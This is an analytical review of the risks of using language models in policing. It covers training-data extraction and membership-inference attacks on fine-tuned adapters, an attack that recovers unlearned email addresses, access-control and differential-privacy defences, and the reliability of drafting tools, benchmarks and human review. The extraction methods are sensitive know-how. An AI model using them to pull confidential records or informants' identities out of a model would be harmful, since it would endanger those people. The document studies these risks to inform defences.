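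Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the training set, so the model sees each record repeatedly. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) made three passes in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, and Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) made between 10 and 25 in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Even with this repetition, a small set can leak fewer secrets than a large one because it contains fewer. Using real German hospital records, Szep and colleagues recovered far fewer names after training on 2,553 pathology reports than after training on 26,306 discharge summaries. They attribute this to the pathology set being smaller and containing names less often.

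Their main finding is that names can leak even when the task doesn't require them. They trained models to plan a patient's follow-up care, with names in the input but never in the answer, and the trained model still gave the names in the records much higher probabilities than the original model had. Relins and Birks's method would expose more if a police force applied it to its own logs. They trained their adapter only on the answers, but those answers include quotations from the report, so the model would learn to produce text that includes the sister's remark about medication.

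### Memorisation, extraction and membership

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extractability, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if training on it made the passage unusually probable. A memorised passage is also extractable if someone can get the model to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues could sometimes support a claim of memorisation at probabilities near 10⁻²⁷, which is far too low for any attacker to obtain the passage by sampling.

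A good model can guess text it has never seen, so whether a passage is "unusually probable" has to be judged against other text. Cooper and colleagues therefore run the same test on similar passages that cannot have been in the training data, such as Wikipedia articles written after training ended. A model that had not seen the suspected passage would score it higher than all of 99 such controls by chance about once in 100 tries. They found that OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters and published training data, completed ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were guesses.

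Personal names are often shorter than ten tokens, so correct guesses are a serious problem for any leak test on police records. In the hospital experiment, Szep and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the 50 tokens before each name. The model produced 13 correct names before it had trained on any of the records and 8 afterwards. An auditor who saw only the second figure would have reported 8 leaks that may have been guesses.

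Membership inference is a different attack, which aims to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers usually report the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a force trained a model only on informants' files, reliably confirming that one man's file was in the training data could be enough to get him killed.

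Noor and colleagues found that membership scores, though they take little compute, are poor at identifying which records are in danger of extraction. One recent score reached above 0.96 for several models when separating training records from others, but in their main experiment it reached only 0.544, little better than chance, when identifying the records that an attacker could extract.

### How much attackers have recovered

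In two recent experiments, researchers fine-tuned small models with LoRA adapters on text containing planted or known secrets, then gave the models the exact words before each secret. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) used phone numbers in emails from the energy company Enron. Noor and colleagues used email addresses and phone numbers from a dataset made for privacy research, mixed into about 75,000 other examples.

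| Experiment | Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 33.5% | 73.6% | – | – | – |
| *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 44.8% | 94.4% | – | – | – |
| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | low | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | – |
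| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2 billion), same 50 secrets throughout | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | 7.7% | 61.7% |

Repetition clearly matters, but the two experiments' leak rates for a single copy are hard to reconcile. The same Llama model output a third of the phone numbers in one experiment and very few of the secrets in the other. The training settings may explain some of the gap. Enron's emails have also been public for two decades, so some of the numbers may already have been in the model's pretraining data, and people repeat their phone numbers in their email signatures. I would not expect a police force's own rate to match either figure, and the force would have to test its own model to find it.

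*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that, with 20 copies of each training text, more than half the output of a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased its training data, while a model with a LoRA adapter copied almost nothing. But Wang and Li let the models write freely, without a hint, and checked 1,000 samples for resemblance to the training data, which were scientific papers. Police forms use standard wording, so an officer who knows the form can supply most of the words that come before a name. Adapters may well leak less than full fine-tuning, but the table shows that they still leak a lot to someone who knows the context. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found little memorisation, even in larger models, with methods that adapt a model through its prompt and leave its weights unchanged.

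The hospital study is the closest to police work, and its rates of exact recovery are very low. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, but covered only 15 different names each time. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack recovered it. This seems to contradict the table, but Noor and colleagues repeated a secret together with its surrounding words, while a surname in hospital files appears in many different sentences. A police record that officers copy from one report to the next would be more like the repeated secrets in the table.

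### Weights have no access list

A file store can attach a list of permitted readers to every file, but model weights have no such control. An adapter holds traces of all its training records in the same weights, which are identical for every user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes the same problem in language models generally, which often use whatever information they have without regard to who may see it. Anyone allowed to query a model may therefore be able to retrieve what it memorised.

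An informant's name may appear only once, in a register that links it to a code number. Recovery rates for text that appears only once range from almost zero to nearly half. Even the low end is little reassurance, because one success could get the informant killed. An attacker does not always need the model to output the name. A corrupt officer who already suspects three men could compare the probabilities the model gives their names after the words "the source is". In the Enron experiment, the model's probabilities separated correct phone numbers from wrong guesses with a score above 0.9, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance. A chat window does not normally display these probabilities, but someone who can ask the same question hundreds of times can estimate them when they are not too small.

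A sealed juvenile record poses a different problem, because the rules on who may see it change after training. Suppose a force trains a model on old case files in January and a court seals one of them in June. An administrator can change the file's permissions within minutes, but this doesn't change the adapter already trained on it. The force also has to find any summaries officers made from the file and any conversations in which the model quoted it. Often the record's existence is itself sensitive, so the model could reveal it without quoting the file, for example by describing the person as previously known to police.

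Deletion is harder still, because training the model further on other material does not reliably remove traces of a record from the weights. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs of people and email addresses, then on unrelated text until they produced fewer of the addresses. The attacker then had the model guess addresses, kept the guesses the model gave the highest probability, and trained a new adapter on them. Recovery of the addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison it rose from 42% to 63%, while the same adapters did not increase recovery from a matched model that had never seen the addresses. The effect was much weaker when the pairs followed no pattern. An email address usually resembles its owner's name, but an informant's code number should not, so the attack would probably work less well on an informant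 register.

The reliable way to delete a record from an adapter is to destroy the adapter and train a new one without the record. This is practical for a small adapter if the force kept a list of the records used to train it. The force would also have to replace any model distilled from the old adapter.

### Defences and their costs

Local hosting prevents leaks through the supplier but not through the other routes. It also means using a weaker model. The single graphics card in the Leeds study limited both the number of parameters and the length of prompts. Because of the prompt limit, Relins and Birks split the 576 logs (out of 2,977) that were longer than 400 words, the longest into 14 pieces. The model classified each piece separately, so it could not use a remark in one piece to interpret another.

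Redaction removes secrets before the model sees them, which protects the prompt, the logs and the weights. A force can remove the words it recognises as names, or it can keep only approved words, as the force in the Leeds study did. An approved list removes even names that nobody thought to look for. But it also removes rare words that carry meaning, such as an unusual drug or a local nickname for a street, and it may keep surnames that are also ordinary words, such as Rose or Baker. Redaction is much less effective against inference, since a phrase like "the only dentist in the village" can identify someone without naming them.

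For retrieval, the defence is to make permission part of the search. In Arceo and Narsing's formulation, a user *u* who asks a question *q* should receive only the documents *d* for which

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit

where θ is a minimum relevance and P is the access policy. They report that this ended leakage between organisations with negligible delay, though they work for the software company Red Hat and were testing their own framework. It matters where the check happens. If the database applies it during the search, the user gets the best permitted documents. If the software filters afterwards, the search may return ten documents of which the user may see one, while other permitted documents further down the ranking never appear.

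A test cited in the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) points the same way. Permission checks inside the database cut leakage between organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Arceo and Narsing's starting rate was 98%, so the two tests must have used very different queries, and the drop to zero is more informative than the starting rate. The survey also shows that protection depends heavily on correct document labels. Some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were wrong, an error rate that is easy to imagine in a case system officers fill in at the end of a shift. Filters that judge confidentiality from a question's wording do worse. One caught only about 74% of restricted requests when users left out the project's name.

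Permission checks also have limits that better labels would not fix. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary permission rules do little to control what a model does with a text once it is in the prompt. Arceo and Narsing's guarantees do not cover administrators with server access, and they note that checking documents does not protect information already in the model's weights. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that protections for retrieval commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

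A police force that wants to fine-tune on restricted material can train a separate adapter for each level of clearance. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one such system, AdapterSwap, which selects and combines adapters according to the user's access. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each adapter a secret key and trains a small network to activate the one adapter that matches the key in the request. Ordinary software that loads an adapter according to the officer's login seems safer to me, because a trained network can misclassify its input.

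Separate adapters suit a force with three clearance levels much better than one with 200 confidential operations, each with its own list of officers. *Permit* (2026) and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) both object that the work of maintaining adapters grows with the number of roles. An officer who is promoted just gets another adapter, but moving a record to a higher level means retraining the adapter that should no longer contain it.

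Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested a method called UnDial, which trains the model to imitate its own earlier output but with lower probabilities for the unwanted tokens. On the discharge summaries, with the 1-billion-parameter model and 32 attempts per name, UnDial cut correct answers from 71 to 43, and the score for the quality of care plans fell from 0.715 to 0.673. The names in this test were different from those the model had unlearned. This suggests that unlearning some names makes a model less likely to reveal others, but it does not show that unlearning can delete a particular record.

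They also tried direct preference optimisation, with text containing personal details as the rejected answer and a masked version as the preferred one. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut correct answers over 32 attempts from 226 to 14, while the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. These are the study's best figures for a model of a size a force might host. But this method trains the model to withhold names, and later fine-tuning might undo that. Li and colleagues found that their attack became much weaker after explicit unlearning, so unlearning can offer some protection against such a reversal, though they used a different unlearning method from UnDial.

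### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee about the weights. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* a training set, and *D*′ the same set with one record added or removed. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

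Here the output is the trained weights, and the same bound applies to anything an attacker later extracts from them. When ε and δ are small, whatever the model leaks would have been almost as likely to leak if the record had not been in the training data.

The usual method first limits, or clips, how much each record can adjust the model during training, so that an unusual phone number cannot have more influence than anything else. It then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. Clipping alone is unreliable. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, it delayed extraction for two models but raised the extraction rate for Gemma 3 from 61.7% to 83.3% with 50 copies in the training data.

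Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, with ε = 1 for each record, one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 99, or a chance of about 2.7%, so the attacker learns very little.

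Suppose the man the attacker is interested in appears in ten records. Removing them all from the training set takes ten steps, and each step can multiply the probability by up to e. The bound for the man is therefore ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000, and the attacker's 1% suspicion could become 99.6% certainty without breaking the guarantee. Over the same ten steps, a δ of 1 in 100,000 grows to about 0.13. These are worst-case limits, and the real leak may be far smaller, but a force that promised the man protection at ε = 1 would be wrong, because that guarantee applies to each record, not each person. The more police records a person has, the weaker their protection.

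In practice, differential privacy has prevented more leakage than it guarantees. Noor and colleagues set ε to 5 per record, which gives a guarantee too weak to be useful for secrets repeated 50 times, as some of theirs were. They still recovered nothing in 9,600 extraction tests, which covered 800 secrets, four models and three training runs of each model. Ten random attempts at each secret also failed. They caution that a stronger attack might succeed. In the hospital study, with ε at 6, differential privacy stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from completing any name exactly, but the 8-billion-parameter model completed 13, the same number as before it was trained on any records.

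Differential privacy can severely reduce a model's performance. One task in the experiment by Noor and colleagues was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking one witness statement against another. Differential privacy cut Llama's accuracy on this task from 79% to 47%, where guessing would score about 33%. Gemma 2 fell less, from 87% to 74%. The loss was slight on the hospital's discharge summaries, but the score on the small set of pathology reports dropped from 0.86 to 0.55. A police force with little data would probably also see a large drop.

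One version of differential privacy protects people instead of records. It groups all the records about one person and limits the group's combined influence, which generally takes more noise for the same ε. Szep and colleagues could not test it because their data did not link records to individual patients. Police data is harder to group because one incident log may name the caller, the suspect, his sister and a shopkeeper, and so belong to four groups.

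## Reliability: errors, omissions and unstable answers

A police model that never leaks confidential information can still get a witness's account wrong. Reliability has four parts, and a model can fail at any one of them while meeting the others. They are factual accuracy, completeness, stability across runs, and calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

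Suppose a woman tells an officer, "About ten o'clock I saw a man in a grey hoodie trying the van doors. I think it was Danny from number 12, but I only saw him from behind." A model turns the recording into a draft statement. A draft that gives the hoodie as black is inaccurate, even if it includes everything else she said and the model produces the same draft on every run. A draft that gets the hoodie right but omits that she only saw the man from behind is incomplete. Every sentence in it is true, but the omission makes her identification of Danny look much stronger than it was.

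Suppose the officer asks the model to grade the identification as weak or moderate, and either grade would be defensible. If the model answers "weak" on Monday and "moderate" on Tuesday, whether anyone knocks on Danny's door depends on chance.

Calibration can only be judged across many outputs. The software might mark a house number as 99% certain and be right. But if only 80% of the details it marks as 99% certain are right, the mark is still misleading, because it gives officers a reason not to check.

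A language model can give stable answers that are wrong, and people can easily mistake that stability for accuracy. Models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *AI police report writing ahead proceed with caution* (2025) reports that the head of Axon, which sells body cameras and report-writing software, has promoted the company's ability to turn down the software's "creativity" to limit invented content. If this means lowering the temperature, drafts will vary less, but software that mistranscribes "fifteen" as "fifty" may then repeat the error in every draft.

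### Nearly 3,000 logs, read five times

Relins and Birks tested accuracy and stability on real police records. Their locally run model, fine-tuned on Boston reports, searched the 2,977 British logs for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They split the long logs, which gave 3,850 segments in total. The model classified each segment five times for each problem, at a temperature of 0.7, producing 77,000 classifications.

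Relins and Birks first took the most common of each set of five grades. This was "none" in 13,104 of 15,400 sets, and all five grades usually agreed. When the model found evidence, its answers varied much more. "Strong" was the most common grade in 663 sets, but all five grades matched in only about half to two-thirds of these, depending on the problem. Some segments got "none" on one run and "strong" on another. The model also could not distinguish weak evidence from moderate, so they replaced the four grades with three: no evidence, strong evidence, and uncertain for everything else.

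One person then checked the labels on 250 segments. The table shows how many labels the reviewer agreed with, then the share of all logs with any evidence of the problem, before and after correcting for the model's errors.

| Problem | "No evidence" correct | "Strong" correct | "Uncertain" correct | Logs with any evidence, raw | Corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 57 of 57 | 9 of 62 | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7) |
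| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 16 of 34 | 11 of 50 | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5) |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 25 of 26 | 27 of 54 | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3) |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 29 of 29 | 5 of 50 | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0) |

The model was very good at ruling problems out, and most of its "strong" labels were right. The exception was substance misuse, where it often took a single instance of drug use, or even drinking, as a sign of long-term drug abuse. The reviewer agreed with only 52 of the 216 uncertain labels and found that 68 rested on evidence unrelated to the problem. For example, the model took hotel stays as signs of homelessness and hospital visits as signs of mental ill health.

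To correct the totals, Relins and Birks drew a random sample, with repeats allowed, from the 250 reviewed segments and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label. They applied those rates to all 3,850 segments, recounted the logs, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times to get a middle estimate and a range. The correction reduced every total in the table, including a drop of more than two-thirds in the homelessness total. But the share of logs with strong evidence of mental ill health rose from 12.1% to 17.1%, because the reviewer had upgraded some uncertain labels.

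Relins and Birks accept the corrected totals as rough estimates but reject using the labels to flag or prioritise individual cases. The correction works on totals because the errors follow a pattern. If the reviewer finds 20 of 50 uncertain homelessness flags irrelevant, a researcher can reduce the total by about 40% without knowing which flags are wrong. But an officer deciding whether to send help to a particular man needs to know whether his flag is wrong, and the model's output does not show this. Running the model five times doesn't solve the problem, because it may mistake the same hotel stay for homelessness on every run.

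Acting only on the strong labels for mental ill health would be safer than acting on every flag, since the reviewer agreed with all 57 they checked, but it would miss many people. The model put 361 logs in the strong category, while the corrected estimate is 510, so about three in ten would get no response. The reviewer also found evidence of mental ill health in 5 of the 131 segments that the model had cleared. If the same rate held for all 2,101 logs it cleared, it would have missed about 80. This estimate is rough because Relins and Birks chose the 250 segments to cover every kind of label, not to represent all the logs.

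The estimates also depend on one reviewer's judgement. Relins and Birks doubt that another reviewer would have changed the overall pattern, because any competent reviewer would reject a hotel stay as evidence of homelessness.

The force's own records would not have been a better standard for checking the model. Control-room staff had flagged 358 logs for mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of them. It found strong evidence in 220 other logs that staff had not flagged. Some of the staff's flags may rest on information from other systems. Police also told Relins and Birks that busy call handlers apply the flags unevenly. A force that rejects the model because of its errors would therefore go back to records that also have serious gaps.

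### Why flags for rare problems are often wrong

Two rates describe how well a model flags a problem. Sensitivity is the share of logs with the problem that it flags, and specificity is the share of logs without the problem that it leaves alone. Neither is the rate an officer most needs, which is the share of flags that are right. That also depends on how common the problem is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

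Suppose a hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and 200 of the 1,000 logs it checks involve mental ill health. It would correctly flag 190 of those 200 logs and wrongly flag 80 of the other 800, so about 70% of its 270 flags would be right.

If a model with the same two rates searches 1,000 logs for something that appears in only one in fifty, it flags 19 of the 20 logs that contain it. But it also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so only 19 of its 117 flags, or about 16%, are right. The model is just as good as before, but about five in six of its flags would waste officers' time, and officers might well start ignoring them all.

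The same effect probably explains part of the pattern in the British logs. The raw total was about 1.3 times the corrected total for mental ill health, the most common problem, and more than three times the corrected total for homelessness, the rarest.

A test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can make a tool look much better than it will be in police work. *CPSDBench* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested fraud detection on 200 fraudulent messages and 200 ordinary ones. A force that scanned everyday messages would find a far smaller share of frauds, and Tong and colleagues warn that the models tended to label too many messages as malicious.

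### Tests written for police work

CPSDBench was an early attempt to test models on Chinese police tasks. It has 12 tasks with 50 to 600 examples each, including real incident reports from a command centre and questions from the exam that qualifies Chinese police for law enforcement. Tong and colleagues ran 14 models on it. The table shows six of the tasks. The last two use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

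| Task | GPT-4 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting incidents into theft, fraud, traffic and injury | 100% | 100% (GPT-4 and Baichuan2) |
| Detecting fraudulent messages | 86.0% | 86.0% (GPT-4) |
| Answering questions about a case file | 68.5% | 82.5% (MiniMax) |
| Police exam | 47.5% | 66.0% (Qwen) |
| Finding names, dates, places, drugs and amounts in drug cases (F1) | 0.63 | 0.63 (GPT-4) |
| Finding who sold drugs to whom, and similar links (F1) | 0.28 | 0.28 (MiniMax) |

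The models behind these scores are more than two years old, and current ones would surely do better. But the order of difficulty makes sense for any model. A model needs only the gist of a report to classify it as theft or fraud. To say who sold drugs to whom, it has to identify both people correctly and get their roles right. Investigators care much more about this second task. Most of the models tested also did worse as the case reports got longer.

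Some low scores came mostly from answer format or safety filtering rather than poor understanding. Several models added explanations when the instructions asked for a bare label, and more lenient marking raised some accuracies by more than 20 percentage points. Software that expects one of four words might not be able to process those answers, even though a person would understand them. iFLYTEK's Spark got almost none of the fraud messages right because its safety filter blocked them.

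The scoring of written text is a more lasting weakness. For summaries and reports, Tong and colleagues measured how closely the model's wording or meaning matched a reference text. Measures of shared wording barely distinguish "she saw a knife" from "she never saw a knife", although the difference could decide a case. On one meaning-based measure, the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.81 for its police reports, higher than GPT-4's 0.75. The higher score may reflect a style closer to the reference reports more than greater accuracy.

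Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, tested advice to officers instead, using a method they call Police Action Scenarios. They divided 1,602 manuals from South Korea's national police into 8,348 entries and wrote 75 questions that an officer might think through before a shift. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answered without access to the manuals. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 15 qualities, and police experts helped check which qualities mattered.

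| Quality | Police manual | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 3.06 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.15 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Completeness | 3.81 | 3.30 | 2.78 | 2.76 |
| Handling of numbers | 3.69 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.84 | 3.57 | 3.59 |

The models' answers were about as readable as the manuals but much less accurate, so an officer could not tell from the quality of the writing whether to trust the advice. Lee and colleagues give examples of answers that contained no factual errors but left out the manual's procedure or a warning about unlawful arrest, so checking only for false statements would not have caught these omissions.

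The gap in the table probably overstates how badly a real police tool would do. The models had to answer from memory, while a force would normally use retrieval to give them the manual. The judging model was also given the manual's answer when it scored each response, which must have helped the manual. Its scores matched the experts' only moderately, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.56 on the five qualities that Lee and colleagues kept as most important (1 would mean the same ranking). The study is therefore good evidence that general models have not memorised Korean police procedure, but little evidence of how well a system would do if it could look the procedure up.

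### How one wrong detail changes a case

Benchmarks count errors but do not measure their consequences. Calder and colleagues examined how errors could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. They give 42 examples of possible effects across 15 tasks and 17 risks. Seven of the risks come from a tool's output, and the other ten come from what users put into it and how it is evaluated, built and maintained. The analysis does not estimate how often these problems occur.

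In one example, a model adds a detail to a witness statement that makes a weak case look stronger, and someone faces a charge when the police should have taken no further action. In another, the model adds a detail to a statement in a strong case. The defence finds it, the witness no longer seems reliable, and the case stops when it should have proceeded.

Correcting the draft may not prevent the second outcome. Calder and colleagues think the police should list the faulty draft among the unused material in the case. The defence could then use it to suggest that the witness had first told a different story, although the model had made up the detail.

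Such an addition appeared in Hertfordshire's trial of ADA, the tool that drafts witness statements. One draft described "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. A tired officer could easily miss such an ordinary phrase, but it could lead police to suspect the wrong person or rule out the right one.

Other errors only show up when someone compares documents. Officers who attend the same incident often write in similar stock phrases, and a model might make their statements almost identical. Even if each statement were accurate, a defence lawyer could use the similarity to suggest that the officers had colluded. A safety filter might also remove swear words from a statement when the prosecution has to prove the exact words of a threat.

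Calder and colleagues also warn about chains of tools. A force might use one program to transcribe an interview, another to translate it, a third to draft the statement and a fourth to summarise the case. If each step kept a detail correct 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the detail would still be correct after all four steps only about 81% of the time. The summary can matter a great deal because 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, after which the judge may rely on the summary when passing sentence.

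### Failures on the record

The best-known British failure involved West Midlands Police, which had gathered intelligence to support a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a football match against Aston Villa in November 2025. The intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. In a January 2026 letter to the chair of Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, which Calder and colleagues quote, the chief constable said the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. The force had previously understood that someone had found the match through Google.

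The match Copilot invented was only one part of the intelligence, so we can't say that Copilot caused the ban. But the error was easy to catch, because football clubs publish their results and anyone who looked for this one would have found nothing. The letter also shows that the force did not know where its information had come from. Thorne points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that asking the model to explain itself would not have settled the matter, since it can invent the explanation too.

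In Utah, a body camera recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background during a traffic stop. The drafting software treated the film as part of the event and produced a report in which an officer "turned into a frog", according to Mahony, in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. That error was obvious, but if the film had been a crime drama in which a character shouted "he's got a gun", the same mistake could have produced a sentence that looked normal in a police report.

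Mahony reports that Connecticut's chief state's attorney has stopped police from using AI to draft criminal reports until they have tested the software and agreed on rules. Public defenders had doubted that a program could match an officer's impressions of a confused scene.

Britain's PoliceAI centre gave similar advice in June 2026. ABC Color's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026) reports that the centre had found forces using commercial AI tools to turn police documents into court files. Its head, Alex Murray, stepped in to stop some of this work until there were adequate controls. He did not object to using AI to search street-camera footage for a suspect.

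IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes the intervention as an order to halt. It quotes Murray as saying that technology in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". The warning is clear enough, but a supplier could not test against it, because the phrase describes how sure a jury must be that someone is guilty and has no agreed percentage even in court.

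### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a police force will accept a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draft statements. It checks some drafts against the recordings and finds no errors. How many must it check before it can trust the result?

If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent drafts would be 0.999ⁿ. The force wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a tool with that error rate, or a worse one, would be unlikely to pass by luck:

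0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, a police force needs to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the force wants to rule out. If the force finds one error, it needs about 4,700 drafts to support the same claim. At ten minutes a draft, checking even the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

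Existing police tests are much too small to support a claim like this. GPT-4 sorted all 400 incidents in CPSDBench correctly, which supports an error rate below about 0.75%. Correct answers to all 75 of the Korean questions would have supported only a rate below about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the test drafts resemble the ones the tool will write on duty. Testing it on three thousand quiet interviews in a police station would reveal little about how it handles a fight outside a nightclub. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation that opposes AI-written police reports, cites customers' complaints that Axon's drafting tool does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and loud places. Its white paper, ACLU (2024), notes that speech recognition makes more errors with Black English and suggests that similar errors could affect people who speak with an accent. A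 force would therefore have to test the tool separately on speech from these groups, since a low average error rate could hide a high rate for some witnesses.

Even a large and varied test applies only to the version the force tested. Suppliers update their models, and an update that improves most drafts may introduce new errors in others. Calder and colleagues warn that a force may not be able to repeat a result if nobody recorded the version and its settings, or if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

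### Do drafting tools save time?

Some vendors promise to cut report-writing time by 80% or more. KQED reported a more modest claim, based on customer feedback rather than measurement, that Axon's Draft One might free 20% to 25% of an officer's day. The tool writes reports from body-camera audio. The police chief of East Palo Alto, California, who was eight officers short of a planned 36, thought it would be "a win" if it sped up reports without making them less accurate. The tool cost his city about $40,000 a year.

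The experimental evidence is less favourable. Sutton describes two studies in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*. The first is titled "No man's hand: artificial intelligence does not improve police report writing speed", and the second looked at what officers thought of the tools after the experiment. According to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), the ACLU argues that people tend to believe AI saves them time even when it does not. If that is true of police officers, their own estimates of time saved are poor evidence for buying a tool.

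Not all officers are enthusiastic, though. Techdirt, drawing on emails that Forbes obtained, describes a seven-month trial in Lafayette of another Axon product, Form One. Many officers found it wasted their time. It got names and number plates wrong even when people had said them clearly on camera, and one officer complained that a form he used to fill in within 30 seconds now took three minutes. This is one town's experience with a product still on trial, but it is consistent with the experiment. Typing is only part of writing a report, and officers still have to make sure the text is right.

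Results for search are better. In the Home Office's account of early trials, police reviewed 800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. The government chose this example to promote PoliceAI, so it is not typical evidence. Still, AI is likely to help more with search than with drafting, because an officer can check a possible match by watching the clip, but has to listen to the whole interview to check a draft statement properly. The software may miss some clips, but those it finds are still useful if nobody had time to watch all the footage.

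Time is easier to measure than quality. The evaluation of Hertfordshire's ADA compared its statements with human-written ones, but the two sets came from different interviews, which could have explained any difference in quality. In a fairer test, officers and the software would write up the same interviews, and reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each statement would count the errors and omissions. Officers also mishear, forget and leave things out, so a tool that makes some errors could still improve on what they write now.

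### What human review catches and misses

Nearly everyone who defends these tools relies on a person to check the output. Murray told the Financial Times that every British force would have a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces. Luck, in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*, cites judicial advice that a human must review, verify and approve every AI output. The disclosure laws in California and Utah also depend on an officer's signature.

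Review works well when an error is obvious from the text alone. A reviewer can reject the claim that the Utah officer turned into a frog without checking the recording. Review also works when the reviewer has the source at hand and checks one simple claim, as when Relins and Birks's reviewer read a quotation about a hotel and rejected the label "homeless".

Small, plausible errors are much harder to spot. Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers* quotes Clark, a prosecutor in the Seattle area, who expects officers to miss some errors in review because they are so small. A draft that changes "I think he had a knife" to "he had a knife" still reads naturally. Omissions are even harder to spot because the officer has to remember what is missing, and the ACLU worries that reading the draft can alter that memory. For example, an officer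 who reads that a man was shouting may come to remember him shouting.

People also check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, described how this might happen in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). An officer compares the first few drafts with the recording line by line. After dozens of good ones, the officer starts to skim and eventually signs a report with an invented fact in it, then cannot explain to the defence how it got there. This warning is based on experience rather than measurement, but it suggests that a tool with rare errors needs a different kind of checking from one with frequent errors.

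LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* covers a report by the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who argues that officers learn to judge evidence by spending hours going through it. New officers who leave this work to a model may never become good enough to notice its mistakes. Ahmad recommends that they keep doing some of it by hand.

Careful review also uses up the time that the tool was supposed to save. For example, Axon's Policy Chat uses retrieval to answer officers' questions about their department's rules. The ACLU notes that Axon promises "instant answers" but tells officers to "always verify with the official policy source". Officers therefore have to open the policy anyway or be responsible if the answer is wrong. The tool might still help them find the right page, but that is a much smaller benefit than the one advertised.

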